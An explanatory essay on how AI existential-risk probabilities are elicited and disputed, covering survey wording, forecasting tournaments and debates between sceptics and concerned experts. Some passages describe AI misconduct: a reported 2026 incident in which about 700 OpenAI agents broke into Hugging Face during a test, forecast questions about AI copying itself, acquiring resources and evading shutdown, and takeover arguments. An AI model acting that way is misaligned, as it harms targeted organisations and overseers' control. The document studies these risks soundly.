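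The list of outcomes people are shown also affects their answers. If AI Impacts had replaced "extremely bad" with separate entries for extinction, permanent disempowerment and lasting tyranny, the three together would probably have received more than 9%, because people tend to assign some probability to every item on a list. Without a list, few people think of AI. Rethink Priorities, a research group, describes polls in which the Existential Risk Observatory asked Americans and Dutch people to name the three most likely causes of human extinction by 2100. Only about 7% of the Americans and 11% of the Dutch included AI. Much of the public's worry about AI may therefore appear only when a pollster brings up the subject.

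### Percentages and "1 in X"

Alongside its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates for the percentage chance of human extinction by 2100. In a follow-up survey of the same sample, it first showed people ten examples of known odds, including 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails, 1 in 300,000 for dying from lightning and 1 in 10 million for a newborn becoming president of the United States. It then asked them to give the chance of extinction by filling in the X in "a 1-in-X chance".

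| Median estimate for 2100 | As a percentage | As "1 in X", after examples | Size of the drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 times |
| Extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 times |

On the second measure, the typical graduate thought a random newborn was three times as likely to become president as AI was to wipe out humanity by 2100.

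The experiment changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so it can't show which caused the drop. Readers argued about this under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. One blamed the format, because people usually see odds used for lotteries and percentages used for elections, where most chances fall between 5% and 95%. Another blamed the examples and proposed testing this with two groups. One group would see the rare events written as percentages, such as 0.0003% for lightning. The other would see only fairly common events written as odds, such as 1 in 6 for a die roll and 1 in 100 for dying in a car accident. If only the group that saw rare events gave tiny estimates, the examples would be to blame.

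The lower answers aren't obviously more accurate. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord puts the chance that an asteroid or comet destroys humanity's future in the next hundred years at about one in a million. That is fifteen times the graduates' figure for extinction from all causes, including nuclear war and engineered diseases. Judging by their answers in both formats, most of the graduates probably had no settled belief and worked one out from whatever numbers were in front of them.

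An employee of the institute, giving a personal view in the same discussion, expected wording to have a smaller effect in the tournament, because most of the experts had already formed opinions and superforecasters are used to thinking in probabilities. The reader who had raised the problem agreed, but pointed out that an effect a thousand times smaller would still be enormous. A thousandfold drop would turn the AI experts' 3% into 0.003%.

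In Rodriguez and Harris's podcast interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024), Karger, the institute's research director, says that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains". He thinks the figures from the tournament (XPT) could be too high or too low. The institute named better methods for low-probability forecasts as a subject for future research in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*.

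### Round numbers and very small chances

People who answer in percentages tend to choose round numbers such as 1%, 5% and 10%. This is honest, because nobody knows enough about AI catastrophe to choose between 6% and 7%. But there are no familiar round percentages below 1%. One in a hundred is ten thousand times as large as one in a million, yet the two are less than one point apart on a scale from 0 to 100.

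Someone who believes the chance is one in a million would have to write 0.0001%. If they round to a whole number, they must choose between 0%, which Cromwell's rule forbids, and 1%, which is 10,000 times too high. If a hundred people share that belief, and half write 0% and half write 1%, their mean answer is 0.5%, which is 5,000 times the chance they all believe.

The scale used to record probabilities can influence the answers of even experts who work with probabilities for a long time. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes a project on cancer of the oesophagus in which experts marked probabilities on a line labelled only with 0, 0.5 and 1. The scale made them uncomfortable, and they seemed to space their marks so that they looked pleasing.

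For chances below 1%, *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) recommends frequencies, such as 3 in 10,000, because percentages would need decimals. It warns against comparing "1 in X" figures, because some readers think 1 in 700 is a greater chance than 1 in 500, since 700 is the larger number. If any of the graduates made this mistake, they would have written a large X to express a large risk, though the examples should have helped them avoid it. Writing a chance in two ways, such as "0.0001%, or one in a million", is a sensible check for both the estimator and the reader.

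Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts survey, considered in October 2025 whether researchers who say 5% really mean something far smaller. In AI Impacts' FAQ, she accepts that many answers of 0% and 1% might stand for tiny fractions of a percent, but this could hardly change the results. If a quarter of researchers wrote 1% and meant practically zero, correcting those answers would lower the mean from 16.2% to about 16% and leave the median at 5%. She also argues that someone who thinks the chance is 0.0001% and wants to give a whole number would write 0% or 1%, so it is hard to see why they would write 5%.

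That is a good answer to the worry about rounding, but it doesn't address the possibility that the scale shapes the belief itself. The college graduates gave a median of 5% for extinction from any cause and later gave one in 15 million, so people's answers can change that much without rounding.

Grace also replies that the effect is extreme and that, as far as she knows, only one study has observed it. She adds that if thinking about other rare events made people cut their estimates, researchers who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines should give lower numbers than their colleagues, but they give similar or slightly higher ones. This is some reassurance, although worried researchers are also more likely to spend time thinking about the subject.

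### A choice of seven boxes

The March 2026 survey at Harvard offered seven ranges instead of an empty box. The lowest was "under 5%", labelled "very unlikely or impossible". The others were 5–20%, 20–40%, 40–60%, 60–80%, 80–95% and above 95%. Someone who put the chance at one in a million had to choose the same range as someone who put it at 4%, and the analysis counted both as 2.5%.

People also take the ranges they are offered as a hint about what is normal. In a 1985 experiment by Norbert Schwarz and colleagues, 16% of Germans reported watching more than two and a half hours of television a day when most options were shorter than that, and 38% did when most were longer. Five of Harvard's seven ranges lay above 20%. The median AI researcher's 5% in 2023 was at the bottom of the second range, so a visitor with the same view might have felt like an extreme optimist.

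The event was a talk by Nate Soares, who co-wrote the study, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, with the physicist Greg Kestin. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on why advanced AI could cause extinction. Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and then the audience asked questions. Of roughly 180 people present, 89 answered both before and after the event.

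The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. That jump again overstates the change, because 61% of people gave the same answer both times. Of the 35 who changed their answer, 29 moved up and 6 moved down, and the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Change in mean (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
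| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| "Expert level" | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

People who knew less about the subject changed their estimates more, although the groups had started with similar ones. Newcomers also gained the most confidence in their answers. The "experts" labelled themselves as such, and the fall in their estimates comes from just two people, so it is very weak evidence that expertise makes people resistant to the argument.

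The study polled people who had chosen to hear about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and it had no comparison group that heard a different talk. Some people may also have felt they ought to look persuaded, even in an anonymous poll. Nobody can tell how much of the gap between this audience and the AI researchers comes from the ranges, how much from the "unimpeded" condition and how much from who was asked.

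### The dispute over the survey's method

Scientific American interviewed several researchers who thought AI Impacts' survey encouraged alarming answers. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He said many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective, and he objected that some required respondents to assume machines will one day outperform humans at everything. Tim van Erven, of the University of Amsterdam, took part and regretted it, because the questions about extinction didn't specify how it would happen.

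The survey's results count against both complaints. Only the "extremely bad" question required respondents to assume high-level machine intelligence, and its mean answer was lower than those of the three extinction questions. Van Erven is right that the general question is vague, but adding a mechanism would probably have made the results more alarming, since the version that gave a cause drew the highest answers.

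Dietterich's broader argument, that merely asking for the probability of extinction promotes the idea that AI threatens humanity, is harder to test. Grace notes that half of the researchers answered questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation, before the survey mentioned extinction. But every researcher who finished had to consider extinction, so the survey can't show what they would have said if nobody had brought it up.

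Margaret Mitchell, then chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, noted that AI Impacts had not invited people from the main conferences on AI ethics. She also suspected that busy senior researchers would ignore the invitation, as she had. Researchers whose work had more than 1,000 citations were indeed only 69% as likely to take part as the average person invited. But of those who did take part, 59% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 58% of all participants. Among people who had spent at least 20 years in their field, 48% did.

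In her 2025 reply, Grace says that her team tested the questions by having people talk through their answers. The survey also asks about the same topic in several ways because earlier surveys showed that wording matters. She concludes that the median researcher gives at least a 5% chance to extinction or something similar, and that this finding is robust across the four questions. The finding does hold for the wordings AI Impacts tried, but all four questions asked for percentages. Giving some researchers a "1 in X" box, with and without examples, would test whether it also holds on a different scale.

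Grace concedes that experts' predictions are often inconsistent and that nobody knows what kind of catastrophe the researchers have in mind. Some of them commented on dangers other than extinction, and she thinks literal extinction may account for only a small part of their estimates. Yet the headlines that Scientific American describes reported a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity, omitting that the question also covered disempowerment.

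## Why do informed people still disagree after comparing arguments?

Better wording would remove some of the disagreement about AI risk, but far from all of it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters and experts answered the same questions, read one another's reasons and had an incentive to persuade one another. After four months, the median AI expert's estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was still about eight times the median superforecaster's.

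### Four months of argument

The tournament's 169 participants went through four stages of forecasting and discussion. The Forecasting Research Institute gave them an incentive to forecast accurately and to write arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate, so they had reason to explain anything the others had missed. Yet *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views.

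People who start with different credences, such as 0.1% and 20%, can share all their evidence and still disagree. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that two perfectly rational people must have equal current credences if they started with the same ones and if their current credences and their rationality are common knowledge between them. For example, if both start at 5%, study different evidence, and announce 1% and 20%, each infers from the other's number that there is evidence pointing the other way, and adjusts. They keep announcing and adjusting until they agree. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, which summarises the result, calls the assumption of identical starting credences problematic.

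Karger and colleagues suspect that people look for support for what they already believe instead of weighing the evidence methodically, which would make the stalemate less puzzling. This is easier when no result will soon prove them wrong. The participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and they overestimated how worried other people were. This pattern fits the explanation, but the extreme long-range forecasts would also appear if those participants sincerely expected AI to become dangerous only later. Sceptics face the same temptation, since nobody can soon check their forecasts for 2100 either.

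Scholars in other fields are also slow to change their minds. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports on academics who worked with their opponents on a disputed question. About 34% said someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% said no one's had, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. Those academics could at least run studies together, but nobody can run an experiment to test a forecast about the year 2100.

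### A second attempt with 22 people

Some readers of the tournament's results thought that the superforecasters had never encountered the best arguments for worrying. In April and May 2023 the institute ran a smaller study with much more discussion. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes its two groups of eleven. The sceptics, nine superforecasters and two subject experts, had all given AI extinction a chance below 1% in the tournament and had explained their reasons well. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, all of whom the team expected to put the risk above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, suggested some of this group.

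The project lasted eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics read essays arguing for concern, and most of them attended question sessions with AI risk experts. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they summarised each other's views and then looked for questions that might resolve their disagreement.

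Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The definition covered only extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. Permanently losing control to AI would not count if the population remained large and prosperous.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
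|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Debate caused little of even this small change. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, three of them because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after GPT-4's release. Another moved some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover that people survive. The sceptics' median rose slightly, but their mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%.

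The organisers picked people who disagreed, so the gap between the groups doesn't show how divided experts are in general. The project was better suited to finding out why they disagreed. Rosenberg and colleagues tested four explanations: that the groups misunderstood each other, that they had different expectations for the years to 2030, that they had different expectations for the longer run, and that they had different general outlooks on the world.

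### Misunderstanding and short-term predictions

Misunderstanding explains little of the disagreement. At the end of the project, each participant listed the best arguments on both sides, and the lists largely matched. Concerned participants knew that the sceptics thought killing everyone would be very hard and that they distrusted theories without real-world examples. Sceptics could explain why it might be difficult to give AI the right goals and why competition might make companies careless. Some people still complained that the other group misread them, and a person can repeat an argument without appreciating its strength.

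To test short-term predictions, the team looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change people's estimates of catastrophe. It narrowed about 250 ideas to 33 questions about events by 2030. Participants estimated how likely each event was and how likely catastrophe would be if it happened. The table gives medians for some of these questions.

| Event by 2030 | Chance it happens: sceptics | Chance it happens: concerned | Risk if it happens: sceptics | Risk if it happens: concerned |
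|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 1% | 25% | 1% | 25% |
| A developer tries to disable its own costly AI system after it seeks power | 5% | 30% | 0.2% | 30% |
| Most of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 3% | 20% | 0.1% | 6% |
| The median superforecaster gives AI extinction at least 5% | 5% | 30% | 1% | 28% |
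| Two major powers are formally at war for a year | 2% | 11.5% | 0.2% | 40% |
| AI solves novel mathematical problems | 20% | 10% | 0.12% | 20% |

The question in the top row did most to bring the groups together. It asked whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would reach that conclusion about the best models. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with a sceptic they call Blake and a concerned participant they call Yael, who began 22.7 percentage points apart. If testers found those abilities, the two would be about 30.3 points apart, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly at all. If testers didn't, the gap would shrink to 19.2 points. Combining the pair's forecasts gives the finding a 22% chance, so the expected gap is:

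0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 ≈ 21.6 points

Answering one of the best questions that 22 people devised in two months would therefore be expected to narrow the gap by about one point. On the team's own logarithmic measure, it would remove about 5% of the disagreement.

Part of the reason is that someone with a very low estimate should expect arguments to rarely raise it by much. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently give more than a 10% chance to later believing it is 1% or higher, because a 10% chance of a 1% estimate already accounts for the whole 0.1%. A sceptic who expects to be persuaded more often than that should raise the estimate now.

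The questions also show whom people trust. Each group's most informative question was whether people like its own members would change their minds. If most of the five alignment researchers halved their estimates, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall from 25% to 6%, but the median sceptic's wouldn't change. It is reasonable to follow people whose judgement you know, since a change of mind suggests they have learned something. But if each side listens mainly to its own experts, new evidence may reach the two groups in different forms.

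### Long-term predictions and general outlook

The groups differed more about when AI would become dangerous than about whether it ever would. Both thought AI would probably outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant intellectual work by 2100 (the sceptics put the chance at 90% and the concerned group at 88%). But the concerned group's median estimate of when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Three of the eleven sceptics said this would never happen.

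The sceptics gave several reasons for expecting this delay of centuries. The last few tasks might be the hardest to automate, as with self-driving cars. Robots might lag far behind software, and an AI without them would struggle to control physical resources. People might also build powerful AI but decide not to use it widely. The median sceptic gave this a 20% chance, and the median concerned participant gave it 4%.

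The team also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes: extinction, a halving of the population, or very low human well-being.

| When AI causes at least one of these outcomes | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At any time in the next thousand years | 30% | 40% |

(The rows are separate medians, so they need not add up.) The groups nearly agree over a thousand years, which is the strongest evidence that timing matters. But they agree only that something very bad, which could be widespread misery, is fairly likely. The median sceptic gave a 0.02% chance that AI deliberately causes extinction by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 12%, which is 600 times higher. The median concerned participant also gave a 32% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity before 2100, and the median sceptic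 gave 1%, so they disagreed about more than whether a few people would survive in remote places.

The remaining disagreement seemed to come from general outlook. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and to doubt arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned group put more trust in such arguments and started from the damage that humans have done to less intelligent species. This explanation is plausible but hard to test, because any disagreement that the other explanations don't account for can be attributed to outlook.

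### What the two sides say they disagree about

A much larger set of conversations points the same way. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, analysed what guests said about AI's risks on Lex Fridman's podcast between 2018 and 2026. They used language models for most of the work, in these steps:

1. Two models, DeepSeek and Claude, separately broke each guest's reasoning into a conclusion and the claims supporting it, including claims the guest had left unstated. A third, GPT-4.1, combined their answers.
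2. The models labelled each claim as a fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value.
3. They paired every optimistic argument about existential risk with every pessimistic one by a different speaker, which gave 9,182 pairs, and judged that the conclusions contradicted each other in 82% of them.
4. For the contradictory pairs, they looked for the claims that clashed and separated root disagreements from those that would vanish if a root disagreement were settled.

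| Type of claim | Example | Share of all claims | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | A personal AI assistant would block manipulation by other AIs | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | AI systems will eventually modify themselves | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Fact | Defences have followed past technological breakthroughs | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value | Human extinction is unacceptable | 16.6% | 11.1% |

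Causal claims and forecasts account for about two-thirds of the root disagreements, far more than their share of what the guests said. Definitions account for only a small share. Values matter less than one might expect, and almost nobody in this debate defends extinction. Values played a larger part when guests argued about AI companions, because they disagreed about whether a friendship with a machine is worth having.

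Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196. That is reassuring, but about three-quarters of the conclusions depended on at least one claim the models had to infer. Podcast guests may also give reasons other than the ones that convinced them. If a guest distrusts all predictions of doom, the models will record his specific objections and may miss the distrust.

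Koçak and colleagues think the existential-risk debate depends on whether AI is more like a designed product, whose makers can foresee what it will do, or more like something that emerges from a process they don't fully control. They compare LeCun and Yampolskiy to show how this leads to different expectations. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually and people to develop defences along the way, as they have with earlier technologies. Yampolskiy replies that there is no second chance after extinction. The two men largely agree about what AI can do today, but disagree about whether the history of other technologies is a guide to AI.

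### Who has to prove what?

Many sceptics think a prediction of extinction needs strong evidence because the outcome would be extraordinary. People are numerous, resourceful and spread across the planet, so an AI that killed billions might still leave many survivors. For extinction to happen before 2100, someone would have to build an AI with the ability and the motive to kill everyone, every safeguard would have to fail, and the AI would have to succeed. People have often told plausible stories about disasters that never happened. On this view, the estimate should start very low and stay there until AI systems do something in the real world that supports the theory.

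It is reasonable to distrust stories, because clever people can argue well for false claims. Suppose a convincing argument for danger would turn up 90% of the time if the danger were real and 30% of the time if it weren't. Hearing the argument would then triple the odds of danger, which would raise one person's estimate from 20% to 43% but a sceptic's only from 0.1% to 0.3%. The same argument can therefore matter a lot to one person and very little to another without either reasoning badly.

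The very low starting point is harder to defend. Humanity's long survival shows that ordinary shocks rarely kill everyone, but humanity has never lived with AI that outperforms people at nearly all intellectual work, which the sceptics themselves expect by 2100. The difficulty of killing everyone is a good reason for a low estimate of extinction, but not for thinking that people would stay in control.

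People on the concerned side think that losing control is the default once humans create something more capable than themselves. They compare humanity's position with that of chimpanzees, and note that the arrival of humans often wiped out large mammals. An AI that sought power for the reasons Carlsmith gives might kill people without hating them, as a side effect of using the land, energy and materials they depend on. They also argue that even if most developers build cautious systems, someone will eventually build one with an unlimited goal, and the cautious systems may be too restricted to stop it. On this view, people who expect things to go well need to explain why.

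This argument gives a good reason to take loss of control seriously before anyone has seen it happen, but it assumes that AI will have lasting goals of its own and act on them. Some sceptics expect AI to remain a tool, while others expect it to absorb human values from the human data in its training. A concerned participant replied that a system can copy human behaviour without sharing human motives, just as a person can predict what an animal will do without thinking like it. AI could absorb human values or only copy human behaviour, and the analogy with animals doesn't help to decide which is more likely.

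Losing control of AI also doesn't necessarily mean extinction. Blake pointed out that people kill the cockroaches in their homes, but nobody tries to hunt down every cockroach on Earth. Many species have survived human dominance, and one concerned participant lowered their estimate after looking more closely at how often other species died out when humans arrived. The concerned side answers that an AI might transform the planet far more thoroughly than people have. That is possible, but it is a further claim about how powerful AI will become and needs its own support.

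In a trial, the side with the burden of proof loses when the evidence is inconclusive. A forecaster with inconclusive evidence still has to choose a number, and the burden of proof doesn't determine which one. Forecasters can't justify 0.1% by saying that nobody has proved AI will kill us, or 20% by saying that nobody has proved it is safe.

### How well have forecasters predicted AI so far?

The tournament's early questions offer some evidence about who understands AI better. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to four AI results. Three were language models' scores on tests of mathematics (MATH), general knowledge (MMLU) and understanding of long texts (QuALITY). The fourth was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which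 AI systems achieved in July 2025.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters more so. If the four results were independent, they would be about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters' (2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7), but the same advances raise scores on every test, so the experts' true advantage is much smaller.

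Experts and superforecasters were both too optimistic about climate technology, and the experts did worse, so these results don't show that experts who expect rapid change are usually right. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, the superforecasters expected $4.50, and it cost $7.50. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple rule that nothing would change or that current trends would continue.

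Accuracy on these short-term questions also had almost no correlation with people's estimates of existential risk, so it doesn't help in deciding whose estimates to believe. Even if the two had been correlated, skill at short-term questions might not carry over to forecasts about the end of the century.

The AI results weaken one of the sceptics' arguments. If they expect danger later because they think progress will be slow, faster progress should lead them to expect some of that danger this century. But it needn't change how dangerous they think advanced AI will be when it arrives. In *Roots of Disagreement*, the sceptics thought AI was more likely to solve novel mathematical problems by 2030 than the concerned group did, but the median sceptic's estimate of the risk would barely have changed if AI solved them.

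### The 2026 break-ins

The sceptics had asked for real-world evidence, and in July 2026 about 700 AI agents inside OpenAI attacked Hugging Face to solve a problem. People who were already worried saw what they had long predicted, that capable systems pursuing an ordinary goal could do harm without anyone wanting it. David Krueger, who runs Evitable, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, told the Los Angeles Times that society could not safely wait for more signs of increasing capabilities.

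The optimists whom the newspaper describes point instead to nuclear power, the population explosion and the Y2K computer bug, which didn't end in the disasters people feared because governments and companies noticed problems and fixed them. The attack came out of a test of how far AI would go to solve a problem, and OpenAI responded by promising closer monitoring and temporarily pausing the training of a powerful model. Optimists add that even a much stronger AI would need people to build and run things in the physical world, which would give people a chance to stop it.

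These readings can be compared with what each side forecast in 2023. One question was whether, by 2030, a developer would try to disable or destroy its own AI system after the system sought power. Autonomous hacking counted as seeking power. The sceptics put the chance at 5% and the concerned group at 30%. If the July attack and OpenAI's response qualify, the concerned group's forecast was better, since it gave the event six times the probability. But it is arguable whether pausing training amounts to trying to disable a system. The conditions in the question about METR are harder to meet, because a break-in doesn't by itself show that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown outside a test.

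By the participants' own answers, a clear "yes" to the question about disabling a system would have left both groups more worried than when the project began, but it would also have widened the gap between them from about 25 percentage points to about 30. The median sceptic would have moved to 0.2% and the median concerned participant to 30%.

The optimists' argument that people are learning to control AI agents is easier to test than either side's estimate of extinction. If the argument is right, serious break-ins should become rarer relative to how much companies use those agents. The Los Angeles Times reports a sharp rise in loss-of-control incidents in 2026, but companies also gave agents far more work that year, so the total alone can't show whether each hour of that work became more dangerous.

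## Can the probability of an unprecedented event be justified?

Both sides of this dispute put numbers on an event that has never happened. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that nobody can justify such numbers well enough for a government to act on them. The two Princeton computer scientists object to using a figure like 10% as a reason for costly public policy, but not to forecasting extinction as an academic exercise or to companies using the results.

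They say a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic by counting past cases, by working from a theory of how the event would happen, or by asking the sceptic to trust expert judgement. They think all three fail for AI.

### Past cases

Past tosses of a coin are an excellent guide to the next one. An insurer's estimate of a driver's risk might vary by 20% depending on which other drivers it counts. The probability of a one-off political event is harder to estimate because it is less clear which past events resemble it. Greece's possible exit from the euro in 2015 could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. Narayanan and Kapoor consider extinction through AI much harder still to estimate. They think past animal extinctions and the industrial revolution are no guide to whether anyone can build superintelligence or keep control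 of it. The starting estimates for extinction in the earlier table give this view some support, since they ranged from 0.1% to 83%.

Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replies that many of the most serious risks have no clear reference class. She worked for Metaculus, a forecasting site, so she has a professional interest in the question. She cites James Acton, who compared forecasting the use of nuclear weapons today to forecasting a modern American election from the results of elections before 1804. Acton still recommends making such forecasts, because doing so makes people ask how the odds would change if, for example, Ukraine tried to retake Crimea.

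Her best evidence is Russia's invasion of Ukraine. On 15 December 2021, forecasters on Metaculus gave an invasion before 2023 a 34% chance, while *Foreign Policy* said that Moscow probably wouldn't attack. The forecast reached 70% on 11 February, two days after Al Jazeera ran a headline saying that Russia would not invade. Russia invaded on 24 February. The forecasts were more useful than the headlines, but this was a much easier question than AI extinction, because Russia had seized Crimea in 2014, satellites could photograph its troops, and the answer came within weeks. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasting works for political events of this kind.

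### A theory of how it would happen

A reliable theory makes it possible to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened. No asteroid has ever ended a human civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would have to be to raise enough dust to darken the skies and ruin agriculture. AI researchers have no comparable theory. Some estimate when AI will match people by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a human brain, but even if that assumption is right, it can't be used to predict whether people will stay in control.

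Plenty of data would not necessarily make an estimate reliable. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal uses a study of 13,000 terrorist attacks over fifty years, in which attacks became rarer in a regular pattern as death tolls rose. Extending that trend to the whole human population gives a 3 in a billion chance that terrorists cause extinction in the next fifty years. Titotal advises readers not to take this figure seriously. The death tolls in the data span three powers of ten, and the extrapolation covers another seven. The trend's exponent also varied between 1.5 and 3 over the period. Over seven powers of ten, that difference alone changes the answer about thirty-billion-fold (10^(1.5 × 7)).

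Carlsmith's chain of premises looks more like a theory of AI catastrophe, but the probabilities he multiplies are his own judgements.

### Expert judgement

Narayanan and Kapoor call subjective estimates of AI extinction risk "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of AI extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. Three-quarters of superforecasters said 1% or less. Few of the participants' written reasons involved a quantitative model. One of the reasons given was that an AI might cool the planet to make computers run faster and accidentally wipe out humanity. Narayanan and Kapoor see nothing in this evidence that makes a forecaster's hunch better than anyone else's.

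Scott Alexander defends probabilities for one-off events in Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024). A space agency would plan differently for a 5% chance of reaching Mars by 2050 than for a 25% chance, but the word "unlikely" covers both. He adds that a probability doesn't measure how much evidence supports it. The chance of heads is 50% for a fair coin, and also for a coin you know is biased if you don't know which side it favors.

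Narayanan and Kapoor cite his post and largely agree with it. They accept that a probability of AI extinction is meaningful, and object only that nobody has justified one. The two coins help their case, because a policymaker needs to know whether her 50% is like that of the fair coin or the coin whose bias is unknown. Ten heads in a row should hardly change her estimate for the fair coin, but should make her almost sure that the other one favours heads.

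Alexander also says that someone who knew nothing about whether AI could destroy the world should answer 50%, though he thinks everyone knows enough to do better. This rule fails when there are more than two possibilities. Someone with no idea which of AI, a pandemic or a war will end humanity can't give each of them 50%, because the total would be 150%.

A milder version of the same mistake is common. In titotal's example, someone asks Ed, who knows little about volcanoes, for the chance that the Yellowstone supervolcano erupts in the next fifty years. He says 5%, because being 99% sure that it won't would seem overconfident to him. The best scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so his answer is about 700 times too high. Knowing little about AI is an equally poor reason to say there is a 5% chance that it turns out badly.

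### Keeping score on rare events

A forecaster who can't explain an estimate might still point to a record of accurate ones. Superforecasters built their records in tournaments whose organisers chose questions likely to have probabilities between 10% and 90%. Tetlock ran the research that identified superforecasters, but in *False Dichotomy Alert* (2022) he, Lu and Mellers expect the benefits of their methods to shrink towards zero as events become rarer. They also concede that nobody had yet tested whether teams chosen and trained this way could handle extreme risks.

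Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate the problem with two imaginary forecasters and a set of events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F knows and reports the true probability of every event. G knows it too but never reports less than 1%, so G's forecast for a one-in-a-million event is 10,000 times too high. Under de Finetti's squared penalty, now usually called the Brier score, it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% confident that F outscores G. Under the logarithmic score, where the penalty is −ln(q) for having given probability q to what actually happened, it would take about a hundred million.

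The calculation runs as follows, with ε standing for G's floor of 0.01:

1. The floor matters only for events with a true probability below ε, which are one in a hundred.
2. On those events, it costs G about ε on average under the logarithmic score and about ε² under the Brier score.
3. Averaged over all events, the gap between F and G is therefore about ε² or ε³, which is one in 10,000 or one in a million.
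4. Luck changes each score far more than that (the variance is about 0.1). The number of forecasts needed grows with one over the square of the gap, which gives 1/ε⁴, or a hundred million, and 1/ε⁶, or a trillion.

These huge numbers depend on F and G answering different questions. If they answer the same ones, they face the same outcomes, and their scores differ only on the rare events. About a hundred thousand questions are then enough under either rule. Only about a thousand of those concern events below 1%, so a test of only such events would need about a thousand questions. Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore wrong that nobody could ever detect the error.

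Their practical point still holds, though. Tetlock's tournaments took four years to cover about 400 questions. Testing smaller probabilities also takes more questions. If none of 300 events happens, a forecaster who gave each a 1% chance looks mistaken, because by her own figures there was only a 5% chance of that. Showing that a forecaster is wrong to say one in 10,000 when the truth is one in a million would take about 30,000 events. Even then, a good record on floods and bank failures might not carry over to AI.

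Underestimates show up much faster under scoring rules. A forecaster who gives a probability of zero to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty under the logarithmic rule. Narayanan and Kapoor infer that people with only a vague idea of the risk do best to report the high end of their range, but strictly they do best to report the average. Someone who thinks the true chance is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million should say about 0.5%. That is close to the top of her range, but it is also the chance at which she would consider a bet fair, so it is hard to call inflated.

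Judging forecasters by the disasters that did happen would be worse. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) describes the "forecaster's dilemma", in which forecasts attract attention only after an extreme event such as the 2008 financial crisis. Someone who predicts a crash every year will eventually seem to have foreseen one. Tilmann Gneiting and Roopesh Ranjan showed in 2011 that giving extra weight to extreme events when scoring forecasts always distorts forecasters' incentives.

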